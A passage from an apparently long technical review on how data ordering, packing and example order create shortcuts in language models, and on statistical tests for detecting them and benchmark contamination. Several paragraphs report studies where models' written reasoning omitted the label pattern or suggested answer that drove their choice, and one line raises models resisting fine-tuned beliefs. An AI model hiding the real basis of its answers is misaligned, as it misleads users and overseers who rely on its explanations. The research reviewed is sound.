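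Packing causes another problem that masking doesn't fix. Developers often join all the documents into one long text and cut it at regular intervals, which splits many documents. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, point out that a program may then use a variable whose definition is in another sequence, so the model learns to produce names that aren't defined in its context. They arranged whole documents to fit the available space, which reduced one type of fabricated output by up to 58.3%.

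### The same neighbour in every epoch

In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a document always has the same neighbour. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on Wikipedia articles and then asked questions that require facts from more than one article. The model had to recall the relevant articles before answering. Each pair of neighbouring articles came from a list compiled for one question, so the two were related. The model could also attend across the boundary between them. The last column shows how often the model recalled the right title but the wrong content.

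| Articles in each sequence | Correct answers | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.6% | 15.5% |
| Two, new pairs every epoch | 63.7% | 11.1% |
| Same two, order reshuffled every epoch | 61.2% | 14.9% |
| Same two, always in the same order | 57.0% | 32.9% |

Changing the pairs improved on training with single articles, but repeating the same pairs in the same order more than doubled the rate of wrong content. Prato and colleagues suggest that the model became worse at recalling an article outside its usual context. This explanation fits the result for reshuffled pairs. If an article always comes second, the model can use the first article to predict it in every epoch, whereas if the order varies, the model sometimes has to predict each article without the other article as context.

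On a second set of questions, always repeating the same pairs in the same order gave about the same share of correct answers as single articles (69.6% versus 69.8%), but again more wrong content (12.6% versus 9.2%). The evidence is therefore stronger for the damage to recall than for the small loss in accuracy.

Blocking attention between the two articles removed most of the benefit of new pairs. When each batch contained 64 articles in total, accuracy was 60.1% with single articles, 61.2% with masked pairs and 63.7% with unmasked pairs. Attending to the neighbouring article can therefore help or harm, depending mainly on whether the neighbour changes.

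### Which traces are shortcuts?

The repeated pairs are the clearest example of a shortcut among these cases, because the neighbour helped to predict the text during training but was missing when the model had to answer a question. Random packing without a mask also harms models, but it is a distraction rather than a shortcut, because an unrelated neighbour offers no useful information.

The traces in Pythia and OLMo are probably harmless for performance. Their developers had shuffled the data, so a text's position didn't help predict its content, and tracking it couldn't lower a model's loss. The same holds for the six groups of aliases, whose facts didn't depend on the stage of training. These traces matter mainly for other reasons, such as proving where a model came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest that a model might recognise and resist beliefs that developers had recently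 inserted by fine-tuning, though no experiment has shown a model doing this.

Anticipatory recovery is harder to classify. The fixed order did lower the loss on the next article, which is useful if the same cycle continues in real use. Otherwise, that loss overstates how well the model retains the articles, because each one is measured just after the model has recovered it, not when its loss is highest in the cycle. Yang and colleagues tested their models only on the training articles, so it isn't known whether a fixed order also affects performance on new ones.

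If training data were shuffled less thoroughly, a model might learn to use a otherwise harmless trace of training order as a shortcut. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that if documents on the same topic came close together in training, a model could lower its loss by favouring what it had learned recently. They doubt that this explains their own results, because it would require the pretraining data to have come in a non-random order. But developers create such an order when they save certain kinds of data for the end of training, and a model might then learn to use recency to predict what comes next.

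## Does in-context learning follow the order of the examples in the prompt?

In-context learning means giving a language model a new task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label. The model continues the text, and the word it adds is its answer.

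The model's answer should depend on the content of the new review. But the prompt also contains the earlier labels in order, so a model could answer from those labels alone. It could copy the last label, copy the most common label, or continue any pattern the labels form. The table shows the answer each rule gives after three sequences of positive (P) and negative (N) labels.

| Labels in the prompt | Copy the last | Copy the commonest | Continue the pattern |
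|---|---|---|---|
| P N P N P | P | P | N |
| P P N P P N | N | P | P |
| P P P N N | N | P | N |

The foragers that followed the alternation of food and poison scored almost perfectly. Following the order doesn't help in an ordinary test of in-context learning, where researchers keep the examples fixed and change only the final review. A rule that uses only the order of the examples then gives the same answer every time, so it is right for half the reviews if half of them are positive.

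### Order sensitivity in GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 four labelled reviews in every possible order. Reordering the reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

They found two biases that help explain this. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the most common answer in the prompt. Similarly, when the model had to recall facts, it repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although that was correct only 24.7% of the time.

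The model could still tell good reviews from bad ones, but one prompt had mostly shifted all its answers towards "positive". It gave "positive" a probability above 50% even for many negative reviews, so it called far too many reviews positive. Raising the threshold for a "positive" answer to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four example reviews on models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. With most of the bad orders, the models chose one label far more often than the other, which is what a rule that ignores content would produce.

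However, a simple rule like "copy the last label" can't explain everything, because an order that fails in one model can work in another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The label patterns that worked best also differed between models, with no obvious system. Correcting the overall shift towards one label raised accuracy a lot, but large differences between orders remained. Neither study reports directly testing whether models continue an alternating pattern of labels.

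Larger models were steadier only on some tasks. For film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 10.7 points with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 to 0.6 with the 175-billion-parameter version. The larger version still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when separating subjective sentences from objective ones.

### Do the labels have to be correct?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much a model learns from the pairing of each example with its label. They replaced the labels of 16 examples with random ones and tested six language models, each in two ways, on up to 26 data sets. Scores fell by only 0–5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and models still did clearly better with the examples than without any. The researchers concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels,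 the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

Despite this result, models may still use the pairing of inputs and labels. With two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so they don't suggest another rule, and a model can still use what it has already learned about film reviews. Labels that are always wrong are a harder test. They lowered the classification score of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, by nearly 10 points, though the scores of some other models hardly fell.

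Recent results are similarly mixed. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of example recordings given to audio models. The models recognised emotions about as well as before, but their transcriptions became noticeably worse. This makes sense because transcription examples are informative only if the text matches the sound. When researchers swap two labels consistently, a model has to learn the opposite of what it knows. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models using in-context learning alone have severe difficulty with this, while in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) every model tested managed it to some extent.

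### How much order still matters

Accuracy depends much less on order in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, most with between 0.5 and 27 billion weights, on ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the examples were reordered, compared with 2.3 when different examples were chosen. If accuracy were normally distributed across orders, the best and worst of ten would differ by about six points. Zhao and colleagues' 39-point gap was an extreme case with only four examples, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is clear. It varies by model, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, had an above-average standard deviation of 2.3 points. Good orders also didn't transfer, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems was only average for another.

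Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, gave ten models 25 example reviews and asked them to rate 200 others on a five-point scale. They put the examples in four orders, two of which grouped them by label. The table shows seven of the models. The first column of figures counts the reviews whose rating changed in any of the orders, with random sampling off. The second gives the share of ratings that changed when the same prompt ran twice with random sampling on.

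| Model | Changed with order | Changed between identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 6.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the whole first column to order because the models made no random choices. That claim is a little too strong, since a busy server can answer identical requests differently even without random sampling, as the Feynman experiment showed. Order may have had little effect on Qwen3.7-Plus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave identical answers to identical prompts even with sampling on, so its 18% almost certainly comes from order. Many of the changes may be small, such as from "positive" to "very positive".

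We can't tell from these figures whether the answers moved towards the last label. Recency bias still occurs in at least some newer models. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how to detect illicit advertising, putting the illicit examples near the end of the prompt substantially raised the number of false alarms. The same study found that sensitivity to order fell quickly as the number of examples grew. But on reasoning tasks, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that accuracy varied more between orders when the prompt contained more worked solutions, perhaps because each solution influences how the model uses the next.

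Majority-label bias also persists. *BiasICL* (2025) found that the rate at which models diagnosed a disease from medical images rose almost linearly with the disease's share of the examples. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a smaller bias in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

### When every example answer is "(A)"

The simplest label pattern is a constant one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with solved examples, and reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was "(A)". The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and they often gave a plausible argument for (A) on the new question and chose it even when it was wrong. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models' explanations never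 mentioned the reordering.

Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. That is the largest drop across two manipulations, the (A) pattern and a user suggesting a wrong answer, so the (A) pattern alone may have lowered it by less. The experiment also doesn't show which rule the models followed, because repeating the last label, choosing the most common label and continuing the pattern all give "(A)". A similar prompt can arise by accident if the examples come from a file that always lists the correct answer first.

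The pattern also affects later models. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) gave all the example answers in a standard computer-science test the same letter. Small models' scores changed most, but larger models' scores changed too.

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 meaningless questions from random words, each with four random options, and labeled one option in each question correct. Reading the questions can't help a model score above 25%, and 13 open models scored about 25% when the correct answers were in random positions. The researchers then moved every correct answer to the same position, in both the five examples and the test questions. Some models then scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

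In its written reasoning, GPT-OSS openly referred to the answers of the earlier questions, while Qwen3-8B used them without mentioning them. Gemma-3-27B used the pattern inconsistently. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and required the full text of the chosen option, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%, although the correct option was still always in the same position. So most of the models had relied on repeating a letter, and either didn't detect the position or didn't use it.

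Reasoning models also fail to mention some influences on their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that when a prompt suggested an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates may not apply to label patterns, which are less conspicuous than a suggested answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models' explanations are generally more faithful than those of other models, but still sometimes hide a systematic bias.

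A model sometimes follows a pattern even after describing an exception to it in its reasoning. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) used images in which one element broke a repeated pattern. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often described the odd element and estimated its correct value, but then answered with the value that fitted the pattern. Longer reasoning was associated with less of this bias, so thinking for longer may help.

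### How training data produces in-context learning

GPT-3 can learn from examples in a prompt, although its developers didn't design its training to teach this. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the ability can come from how training data groups related items. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Santoro's earlier experiments had reassigned the labels in every episode, but here each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels in its weights or look them up in the sequence.

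In some sequences, all the characters were drawn at random. In others, which the researchers call bursty, the class of the final character appeared three times among the first eight characters. Ordinary text is bursty too. An unusual surname may not appear for thousands of pages and then appear ten times on one.

Burstiness creates a shortcut, because if only one class appears three times, its label is always the correct answer and the network can ignore the characters. Chan and colleagues therefore made a second class appear three times as well. Picking one of the two most common labels is then right half the time, and copying the last label is right three times in eight if the order is random. Both rules are still far better than guessing at random among 1,600 labels, so the network may well learn to favour repeated labels. But to be right more than half the time, it has to compare the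 characters or have memorised their labels.

The test for in-context learning used two new characters, each shown four times, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to them at random. The final character was equally likely to be either one, so shortcuts like copying the last label or counting labels score 50%, the same as guessing.

Networks did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty. They also did better with 1,600 classes than with 100, and when each class had several possible labels, presumably because these changes make memorising harder. The same changes usually made the networks worse at remembering labels without help from the sequence. Networks could both learn in context and remember labels when a few classes were very common and most were rare, roughly like words in natural languages. Recurrent networks trained on the same data didn't learn in context at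 all.

In-context learning thus depends on a regularity in how examples are grouped. The other items in a sequence help predict the label, just as the other images in a batch did in Ioffe's experiment with paired images. Unlike the pairing in that experiment, this regularity still holds when the model is used, because people normally put relevant examples in a prompt.

*Contrast Matters* (2026) studied models trained on real language tasks with examples in the prompt. It found that when the examples within a sequence are too similar, models learn to copy labels indiscriminately.

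### When the ability fades

In-context learning can also disappear with longer training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with only bursty sequences and trained for up to 50 million steps, about a hundred times longer than before. The networks learned to use the sequence and then gradually stopped, while their training loss continued to fall. The decline was slower with more classes, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

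The networks' later strategy still depended partly on the sequence, however. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller network on sequences with two labelled characters, then tested it with the two labels swapped. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels. Later, it gave each character the label it had always had in training, but could do so only if that label appeared in the sequence. It used the sequence as a list of possible answers and its weights to choose among them. This resembles Min and colleagues' account of why random labels do so little harm. In-context learning persisted when the final character was an exact copy of one in the sequence instead of a different drawing of the same character.

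It isn't clear that large language models lose the ability in the same way. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed its development with prompts that define endings for invented words. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak", and an example shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". The correct form of "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the most similar example produces "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied form, eight preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size didn't determine which form a model preferred, since Pythia-12B preferred the copied form and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B preferred the correct one.

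OLMo-2-7B became better at this very late in training. After 336–630 billion tokens, the word "many" in the question began to influence its answer more than the conflicting example did, but the model chose the correct form more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion. It could write the form without a list of options after about 3.6 trillion. The model was therefore still gaining the ability at a stage when the small networks' results might suggest it would be losing it. One reason may be that language has a huge number of rare words, and the small networks kept the ability longest under that condition. But most of the 16 training runs that Yang and colleagues examined never reached reliable accuracy, so it is hard to generalise from OLMo.

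### When the pattern is real evidence

An answer that follows a label pattern isn't always a mistake. On the random-word questions, following the pattern was the only sensible strategy, because the questions contained no information, the five examples had the same answer, and the pattern continued in the test.

A short calculation shows how much weight a constant pattern deserves. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all prompts have the correct answer in the same position every time, with each position equally likely, and the rest have it in random positions. After $k$ examples with the same answer, on questions with $m$ options, Bayes' rule gives

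$$\frac{P(\text{same answer again})}{P(\text{a particular other answer})} = 1 + \frac{q}{1-q}\, m^k.$$

If one prompt in a hundred has the same answer letter for every question, then after five examples with the answer (A) out of four options, (A) is about 11 times as likely as (C) to be the next answer, before taking the content of the question into account. (C) is still the better answer if the content favours it by 100 to 1, but (A) is better if the content favours (C) by only 3 to 1. A model should therefore follow the pattern on questions it can't answer and ignore it on easy ones.

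By this standard, some models rely on patterns far too much. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with up to 8 billion weights eight examples that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the examples had both labels. Without examples, models from this group got 90–100% of such descriptions right. If there are two possible labels and $q$ is one in a hundred, seeing "cat" eight times makes it only 3.6 times as likely as "dog" to be the next label. A phrase like "barks, fetches sticks" should easily outweigh that.

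This conclusion depends on $q$, though. If half of all such prompts were constant, the ratio would be 257 to 1, and "cat" might be a reasonable answer. Liu acknowledges that identical labels are strong evidence for a constant answer, but argues that another result doesn't fit a Bayesian explanation. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. This argument isn't very convincing, because eight nonsense labels in a row are also good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense.

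Liu found a better sign of error inside Llama-3.2-1B by reading off the answer that each layer favoured. The middle layers favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time, even after eight "cat" labels, but the last few layers reversed this. The model had therefore extracted the right answer from the description and then gave it too little weight.

How much weight a model should give the most common label depends on how the examples were chosen. If a hospital's examples are a random sample of its patients and 80% of them have a disease, a model should diagnose the disease more readily, as the models in *BiasICL* did. If a doctor picked four clear cases and one healthy patient as illustrations, the model should ignore the proportion. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so a model can't distinguish them unless the user explains in the prompt how the examples were chosen.

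## How can one detect that a model relies on order or grouping?

To tell whether a model uses the content of its examples or something about their order and grouping, one has to change either the content or the arrangement and keep the other the same. An ordinary test score can't distinguish the two. Some checks need only the labels and the data collection records, so one can run them before training.

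### Runs in the labels

A run is an unbroken stretch of the same label, so the sequence CCDCC has three runs. Key (1999), in *Using Runs to test for randomness*, gives the mean and variance of the number of runs $R$ in a random sequence with $a$ labels of one kind and $b$ of the other:

$$E[R] = \frac{2ab}{a+b} + 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[R] = \frac{2ab(2ab-a-b)}{(a+b)^2(a+b-1)}.$$

For ten cats (C) and ten dogs (D), the expected number is 11 and the standard deviation is about 2.18.

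| Sequence of 20 labels | Runs | Standard deviations from 11 |
|---|---|---|
| CDCD… (strict alternation) | 20 | +4.1 |
| Ten C, then ten D | 2 | −4.1 |
| CCDDCCDD… (pairs) | 10 | −0.5 |

Only two of the 184,756 possible arrangements have 20 runs, and only two have 2 runs. The third sequence passes the runs test easily, even though its pattern makes every label predictable, because the test compares only neighbouring labels. The test is reasonably powerful when each label depends on the one before, according to a 1947 result cited in *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (2020), but it can miss longer patterns. Autocorrelation, which compares labels a fixed distance apart, detects this one. None of the 18 pairs of labels two places apart match, whereas about 8.5 would match after a shuffle. Checking many distances produces some false alarms,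 about one for every 20 distances checked at the usual 5% threshold.

A significant result means that the labels aren't in random order, but the order may still be of little use for predicting them. With 100,000 balanced labels, 1% more runs than expected is already over three standard deviations, yet always guessing that the label will change is right only 50.5% of the time. The test also has to use the order in which the labels were recorded, because labels recorded in solid blocks will pass if somebody has since shuffled the file.

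Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023), in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for order in the inputs instead. Their program finds the ten examples most similar to each example and measures how far away they are from it in the file. If similar examples tend to be close together in the file, the data probably drifted or came in clusters. In simulations, the method detected a gradual shift, a sudden change in spread and a dependence on earlier values. A standard autocorrelation test struggled with the sudden change. The method also found a stretch of 250 aeroplanes in a set of about 2,500 otherwise random photographs.

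However, it would probably miss strict alternation. The examples most similar to a cat would then be an even number of places away, and these distances would be distributed almost exactly like those between random pairs. It therefore complements a runs test but can't replace one.

### What can a predictor do without the content?

An order-only baseline measures how well the order alone predicts the labels. It is a predictor trained only on the index, recording time, file name, session or patient number, with the same train-test split as the real model. If the baseline scores 90% and the model 92%, the model's score is poor evidence that it has learned the task.

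The baseline needs to be flexible enough to find the pattern. In the sequence of pairs above, a single cut-off on the index gets at most 12 of the 20 labels right, while a rule that uses the two previous labels gets every label after the second right. For block designs, a good first baseline is to copy the label of the training example nearest in time. A low score rules out only the information and rules that someone tried. Unrecorded factors, such as the operator or the room, may still predict the label.

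A high baseline score shows that a cue exists, but not that the model uses it. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the model's can understate what the model learned from content, because the two sources of information may overlap. If order alone gives 80% and content alone also gives 80%, a model with both may reach only 85%. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs of benchmark contamination in a model's internal activations, uses a difference of this kind. It compares a classifier trained on the activations with one that has only nuisance information, and shuffles the labels to see how large a difference chance would produce.

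### Removing the event

If the content comes from an event, such as the release of a gas or the appearance of a picture, one can test the model on recordings from before the event. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the content, as it did with the gas sensors. Training a new classifier on the earlier recordings shows whether they contain a cue, while testing the finished model on them shows whether that model can use the cue there. The second test can miss a cue if the earlier recordings differ too much from the training data, as may have happened with the blank screens in the EEG dispute.

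Preprocessing can also hide the cue, as it did in the first moments of the gas recordings. And a cue may appear only in the response to an event, as Duncan, van Moorselaar and Theeuwes (2023) recognised in *Pinging the brain to reveal the hidden attentional priority map using encephalography*. Their 24 volunteers searched displays for an item with a unique shape, which appeared most often in one location for several blocks at a time. Between searches, a classifier could identify this location from the EEG, but only after a bright flash on the screen. Its failure without a flash is evidence against a cue in the background signal. But the brain's response to flashes could still have changed slowly over the session, so the researchers needed another test.

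### Invented labels

The other test keeps the recordings and replaces the labels with arbitrary ones on a similar schedule. Duncan and colleagues divided part of the session into three invented phases. Each began near the end of one location's period and ran into the beginning of the next, so no phase had a single favoured location. The same type of classifier performed at chance on these labels. In the disputed EEG experiments, by contrast, classifiers predicted meaningless block numbers almost perfectly from unfiltered signals.

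A high score on invented labels shows how much time alone can predict. A low score is less conclusive if the invented phases differ from the real ones. Here, each invented phase contained a changeover, which may have made it less uniform and so harder to recognise. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify where the target had been in the previous search. The classifier still worked after a flash, though less well, and slow drift can't easily explain this because the target's location changed from trial to trial.

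Shuffling the labels trial by trial is not a substitute. Real labels that come in long blocks change slowly, as drift does, so the two can match by accident. Shuffled labels change every few trials and rarely match a slow drift, so comparing against them makes an accidental match with the real labels seem far more significant than it is.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, show how large this error can be. Many studies had reported brain cells whose activity followed the value of an action, meaning the reward an animal expects from it. The researchers simulated cells whose activity drifted randomly, independently of the task. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as value cells, compared with about 10% expected by chance. More trials don't help, because they raise the analysis's statistical confidence without removing the drift.

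Their solution is to compare each cell with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions. A real value cell should fit its own session unusually well. This reduced the false alarms among the simulated cells to the expected 10%, but it also found only 29% of real value cells instead of 42%. In recordings from rats, the share of apparent value cells fell from 32% to 3.6%. The method needs sessions with different schedules. If every session follows the same order, action values from other sessions fit a cell just as well as those from its own, and the test can't detect value cells.

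### Holding out whole blocks

Block-held-out evaluation tests the model on the same task, but with blocks, sessions, people or sources that are absent from the training data. Evaluators usually repeat this until each group has been held out, then compare the average score with the score from a random split. A much lower average suggests that the model recognised the group. Both splits should have the same amount of training data, because training on fewer examples may itself lower the score.

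The EEG dispute showed that the gap can overstate the problem when people or groups really differ, and understate it when every session presents the classes in the same order. Held-out blocks can't help if each class occurs in only one block, because leaving out the block also leaves out the class.

The held-out groups should match the intended use. A hospital that wants to diagnose new patients should hold out patients, and one that wants to sell its model to other hospitals should hold out hospitals. For data that drift over time, Cummings and colleagues recommend testing on the most recent examples, which are the best available guide to future ones.

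### The same examples in different company

Batch regrouping tests keep the trained weights and the test examples and change only which examples share a batch. For a network with batch normalisation, three scores are useful:

- The score with population statistics, or with one example at a time, is what matters in ordinary use.
- The score on random batches with batch statistics shows the effect of changing the statistics.
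- The score on batches put together as in training, again with batch statistics, shows the added effect of the grouping.

If the last score is much higher than the second, the network gets information from the other examples in the batch. A gap between the first two scores can come from a mismatch in statistics. The experiment with two images of every class therefore needed a test on random batches before the gap could be attributed to the pairing. Testing with batches of one can mislead if the layers still use batch statistics. If a layer has a single value per example, that value equals the batch mean, so the layer outputs the same thing for every input.

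One can also fix a single example, change the other examples in its batch many times, and count how often its prediction changes. Rounding can cause tiny differences, so the comparison needs a tolerance or a control that repeats the same batch. A more direct check is to calculate the gradient of one example's output with respect to another example's input, which should be exactly zero if the network processes them separately. This check can miss dependence between examples that arises when experts choose their tokens, because a small change to one token often doesn't change the selection. For a text generator, it is better to replace a later token and check whether the outputs at earlier positions change, which they should never do.

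One can compare an embedding model's accuracy when the wrong answers come from many sources with its accuracy when they all come from the same source as the right answer.

The equivalent test for models with memory is to present the same examples in new orders. One can try every order if a prompt has four examples, or a random sample of orders if it has more. Running the same order twice shows how much the answers vary even when the order stays the same. An order that contradicts the suspected pattern is more informative than another random one. If the task itself depends on order, as weather forecasting does, a change in accuracy after reordering does not indicate a fault.

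### Has a language model seen a benchmark?

A similar comparison can show whether a benchmark's questions and answers were in a language model's training data, which would inflate its score. Public benchmarks usually come as a file with the examples in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may have learned that order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the probability a model assigns to the whole file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns when the examples are shuffled. The test needs only these probabilities, not the model's weights or training data.

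Suppose one tries $m$ random orders and finds that the model considers $r$ of them at least as probable as the published one. If the examples are exchangeable and the model never trained on them, the published order is just one more random order. It is then equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking (ignoring ties). The probability that $r$ or fewer of the random orders do at least as well is therefore

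$$p = \frac{r+1}{m+1}.$$

With 99 random orders, two of which beat the published order, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why using $r/m$ as the p-value gives too many false alarms. With 20 random orders and a threshold of 5%, $r/m$ raises an alarm when $r$ is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

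Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that adding one shuffle can make a real effect harder to detect. At a 5% threshold, both 99 and 100 shuffles allow at most four to beat the published order, but the 100th shuffle adds one more chance to exceed that limit. They recommend choosing the number of shuffles $m$ so that $m+1$ times the threshold is a whole number, as with 99. In this case, the extra shuffle lowers the chance of detecting the effect by less than one percentage point.

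### How sensitive the test is

The p-value can't fall below $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence would require an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by dividing the file into shards, groups of neighbouring examples. They shuffle each shard separately and calculate

$$s_i = \log P(\text{shard } i \text{ in published order}) - \text{average of } \log P(\text{shard } i \text{ shuffled}).$$

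A t-test then shows whether the average of the $s_i$ is above zero by more than chance would explain. With 50 shards, an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, $t = 0.4\sqrt{50} \approx 2.8$ and the p-value is about 0.003. The published order only has to be more probable than the average shuffle in most shards, not more probable than nearly every shuffle. This helps because a model may assign high probability to certain shuffles for other reasons, for example if they put two near-identical questions next to each other.

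To measure the test's power, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, that deliberately included ten test sets of 500 to about 1,500 examples each.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values with shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | $2 \times 10^{-11}$, $3 \times 10^{-13}$, almost zero |
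| 50 | PIQA and two MMLU subjects | almost zero |
| 100 | One MMLU subject | almost zero |

In a second experiment, the test couldn't reliably detect sets that appeared only once. It detected some of the sets that appeared two or four times, and became fairly reliable at about four copies. Larger models tend to memorise more, so the test may need fewer copies to work on them.

Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). Of the 28 tests outside MMLU, only Mistral's on the science questions of ARC-Easy gave a p-value below 0.05. It was 0.001, or 0.028 after a simple correction that multiplies it by the number of tests, and they regard the result as borderline. For MMLU, they first removed 14 subjects in which even models that couldn't have trained on it appeared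 contaminated. The p-values were then 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral, which they treat as suggestive but not as proof.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applies the test to multilingual benchmarks and reports much more contamination. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama2 7B and Mistral 7B all had p-values below 0.001 on data sets such as XQUAD and XCOPA. But XQUAD lists several questions about the same paragraph in a row, and a model that had never seen the file might also assign that order a higher probability. The test did not flag the base version of Gemma, which is some evidence against this explanation.

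### When the published order isn't random

The test's guarantee depends entirely on exchangeability, an assumption that can easily fail, as Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) show in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*. They used 10,000 shuffles to test models that answer questions about medical images. On PathVQA, LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002, which suggested it had trained on the benchmark, but BLIP-2, an older general model with no known medical training, had a p-value of 0.0016. They attributed this to the order of the file, since PathVQA groups its questions by source. The evidence of contamination is better on another benchmark, SLAKE, where Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005, while BLIP-2 and a second general model, InstructBLIP, had 0.31 and 0.97.

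The choice of control model mattered a lot. On PathVQA, InstructBLIP's p-value was 1.000, so if it had been the only control, the false alarm would have been mistaken for a real finding. Xu and colleagues also sorted the examples by a code unrelated to content and found that the signals disappeared. This second check can't determine whether the signals came from the memorised sequence or from the grouping by source, because the new order removes both.

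Their most consistent result was on a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, where five models had p-values of 0.0028 or less and BLIP-2 had 1.000. They interpret this as contamination in the five models, with BLIP-2 as a clean control. But a p-value of 1.000 means that practically every shuffle did at least as well as the published order. For a clean model, that should be about as rare as a p-value of 0.0005, unless many scores were tied. The order of the file may therefore affect even a model that never trained on it, which makes the other five results harder to interpret.

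Benchmark creators can solve the problem by shuffling the examples at random before publication and stating that they did so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues more generally that a test can prove that a model trained on certain data if the data's owner drew it at random from a known set of alternatives before anyone collected it.

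### If the developers shuffled their training data

The test still works when whole documents are shuffled, because a benchmark file that counts as one document keeps its internal order. If the developers split the file into separate examples and shuffled those, the published order never appeared in training, so the model could have memorised every answer without the test detecting it. The test could also miss training on paraphrases or on the sources the benchmark's creators took their questions from.

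A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes a search for uncontaminated pairs among 14 models and four benchmarks that combined the sharded test with two other methods. This is sensible because the methods detect different traces. With 56 pairs and a threshold of 0.05, the sharded test alone would produce about three false alarms if every model were clean. In this search, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, which only removes a usable pair.

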